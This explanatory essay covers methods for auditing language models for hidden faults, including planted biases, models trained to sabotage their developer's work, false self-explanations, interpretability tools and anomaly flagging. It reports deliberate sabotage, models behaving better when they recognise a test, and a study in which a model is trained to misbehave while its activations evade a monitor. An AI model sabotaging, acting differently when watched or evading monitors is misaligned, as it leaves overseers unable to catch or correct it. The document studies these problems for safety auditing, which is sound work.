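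The way researchers plant a behaviour can also distort the results. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the *AuditBench* models before testing another method on them. Only seven reliably showed the behaviour they were supposed to have, and the method worked on all seven. An investigator who finds nothing in one of the other six may have had little to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of 163 medical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. Investigators who could only converse with a model succeeded much more often if it readily stated its bias (a correlation of 0.79), so such audits partly measure how readily a model states its bias.

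Testing alone can be enough if a model does not hide its faults. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, studied five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage their developer's work openly. An automated program held about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a human reviewer who read some of the worst ones identified all three saboteurs. The program's summaries exposed only one, omitting clear examples of sabotage by the other two that were buried among thousands of conversations. Catching those two required a more careful reading of the test results, but no explanation of the model.

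### When a model gives a false explanation

A tool that examines a model's internals may seem useful only because the investigator didn't ask the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by known rules. A rule might depend on three of ten facts about a car. Some models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some gave a false one that named irrelevant facts.

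Another language model saw ten decisions by each model and had to predict the rest. The table shows how often it was right.

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| What the model wrote when asked for its reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

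Asking the model worked best when it was truthful. When it was not, the best method was relevance patching, an internal method that estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the decision. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the ten decisions alone. They mostly showed which facts were represented in the model, whether or not its decision depended on them, so the investigator got something like a correlation instead of the cause it needed.

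Relevance patching helped more when there were fewer example decisions. With three examples and no truthful explanation, it raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, compared with about four or five points with ten examples. An explanation of the model is therefore most valuable when people have few test cases, as with rare conditions. But these rules were short and each input had ten labelled parts, so researchers can expect more trouble with ordinary language.

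### Behaviour that nobody planted

A planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find by examining a model's internals. Training a model on one narrow subject can leave traces of that subject in its activations even when the input doesn't mention it, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. Ordinary faults may not leave traces of this kind.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected faults that had arisen on their own. In one of them, a model called Gemma had to explain a piece of code containing this function:

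randomNum(max, min) = a random whole number from 0 to max − 1, plus min

With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made that mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the misleading names had caused the error. The researchers learned this by changing the model's input without examining its internals, so they found a causal effect but not the mechanism.

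They collected thousands of such results and used them to test three tools for reading activations, which had all helped in earlier audits of planted behaviour. A language model was given a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and had to predict whether the change would affect the fault. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools usually detected the relevant part of the prompt and the faulty behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool describes activations in ordinary language, and its descriptions included the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where a change had an effect.

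This is a severe test in Watson's sense, because a useless tool would probably have failed it. It is more credible because three of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which helped to develop some of the tools. But the researchers excluded methods that alter activations, since altering them comes close to running the experiment whose result the tool was supposed to predict. Relevance patching was also not among the three tools. The test covers only faults that somebody can investigate by editing a prompt, and people most want internal tools for other faults.

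Some researchers accept that the tools cannot confirm a cause but value them as a source of ideas. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases and found that a language model could guess the cause in each from a description of the behaviour alone. In one case, a model had answered an English question in Russian, and a tool suggested that its training data included translated questions paired with untranslated answers. An idea from inside the model is still useful if nobody would otherwise have thought of it, but these four cases do not show that this happened.

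### Flagging outputs produced for unusual reasons

Most of these methods require a person, or a program acting for one, to recognise a fault. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, proposed a way to avoid this. Researchers would first explain why a model gives the outputs it does on cases they trust. A program would then check whether the same explanation accounted for each later output, and flag any output it did not account for, even one that looked normal.

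In one of ARC's examples, a system guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. Normally the picture shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If someone tampers with the camera, the picture may look the same for a different reason. People who judged the system by the picture would then miss the tampering, even though the usual explanation for the picture would no longer apply.

The proposal is attractive because nobody has to guess in advance what the fault will be, which was the difficulty in the study of planted shortcuts. Nobody has to understand the explanation either, as long as a program can check it, so the explanation could be far too long for a person to read.

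The program would not catch a fault that was already part of the model's normal behaviour. If a Covid model has always relied on the letters in the corner of the X-ray, the program would treat that as normal and flag the cases in which the model relied on something else. An unusual reason may also be harmless. A sepsis model might raise a correct alarm about a baby with a rare condition for a reason it had never used before. Someone would have to investigate every flag, and staff would start to ignore the flags if too many were false alarms.

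So far researchers have demonstrated only parts of this. In 2024 Jason Gross and his colleagues reconstructed how very small networks pick the largest of a few numbers, then used the reconstruction to prove that the networks are right at least a certain share of the time. The same year Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tried to estimate how often small language models would produce extremely rare outputs. Using a simple description of the activations gave better estimates than ordinary sampling, but searching for inputs likely to produce the output gave the best estimates of the three.

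Other researchers have tried a cruder baseline. They record the usual range of a model's activations and flag anything outside it. In 2024 Luke Bailey and his colleagues showed that an attacker can train a model to misbehave while its activations stay within that range. A full explanation of the normal behaviour might be harder to evade, but nobody yet knows how to produce one for a large language model.

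### How much to rely on internal evidence

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that interpretability is urgent. He thinks developers cannot rule out dangerous behaviour by testing, because they cannot imagine every situation in which it might appear. He wanted researchers to be able to examine a model much as doctors scan a brain, and set the goal of reliably detecting most problems this way by 2027. He cited the contest with the hidden objective as early evidence that this could work, but worried that AI might become very powerful before researchers could do it.

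The following month Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. Current tools capture only part of what happens in a network, and the deception might be in the part they miss. Researchers also have no known correct explanations to check theirs against. He doubts that testing behaviour will be reliable either, especially for systems cleverer than their testers. He recommends combining several imperfect methods, including interpretability.

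Amodei and Nanda disagree less than this suggests, since Amodei was describing a goal and Nanda was making a forecast. The 2026 experiments support Nanda's view of the current tools, though Amodei's target date has not arrived.

The hardest part of Nanda's argument to answer concerns inspections that find nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and that an inspection finds such faults 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean inspection, the chance of a fault is

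(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

If the inspection finds only 20% of faults, the chance falls no lower than about 8%, so a clean result is only weak evidence that the model has no fault. Researchers can measure the 80% detection rate by planting faults, but the rate might be only 20% for faults that arise on their own. Combining methods helps only if they miss different faults. If behavioural tests miss 20% of faults and inspections miss 50%, the two together miss 10% when their failures are independent. They still miss 20% when the inspection misses every fault that the tests miss.

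Developers already publish internal evidence in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. Karvonen and colleagues describe how Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) use it for questions that conversation cannot settle. These include whether a model recognises a test without saying so, whether it is thinking about the program that will grade its answer, and whether it has something like negative emotions that it does not express. Nobody has an independent way to check the answers, and the cards mostly warn readers not to rely on them too much.

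Anthropic's researchers weakened the activation patterns in Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent recognising a test, then ran the tests again. The model misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the tests. Repeating the tests on the unaltered model could not have shown this. Weakening any pattern might damage a model, so the researchers also need to measure the effect of weakening unrelated patterns. With that comparison, they can estimate a causal effect by counting how often the model misbehaves, even if they don't fully understand what the patterns represent.
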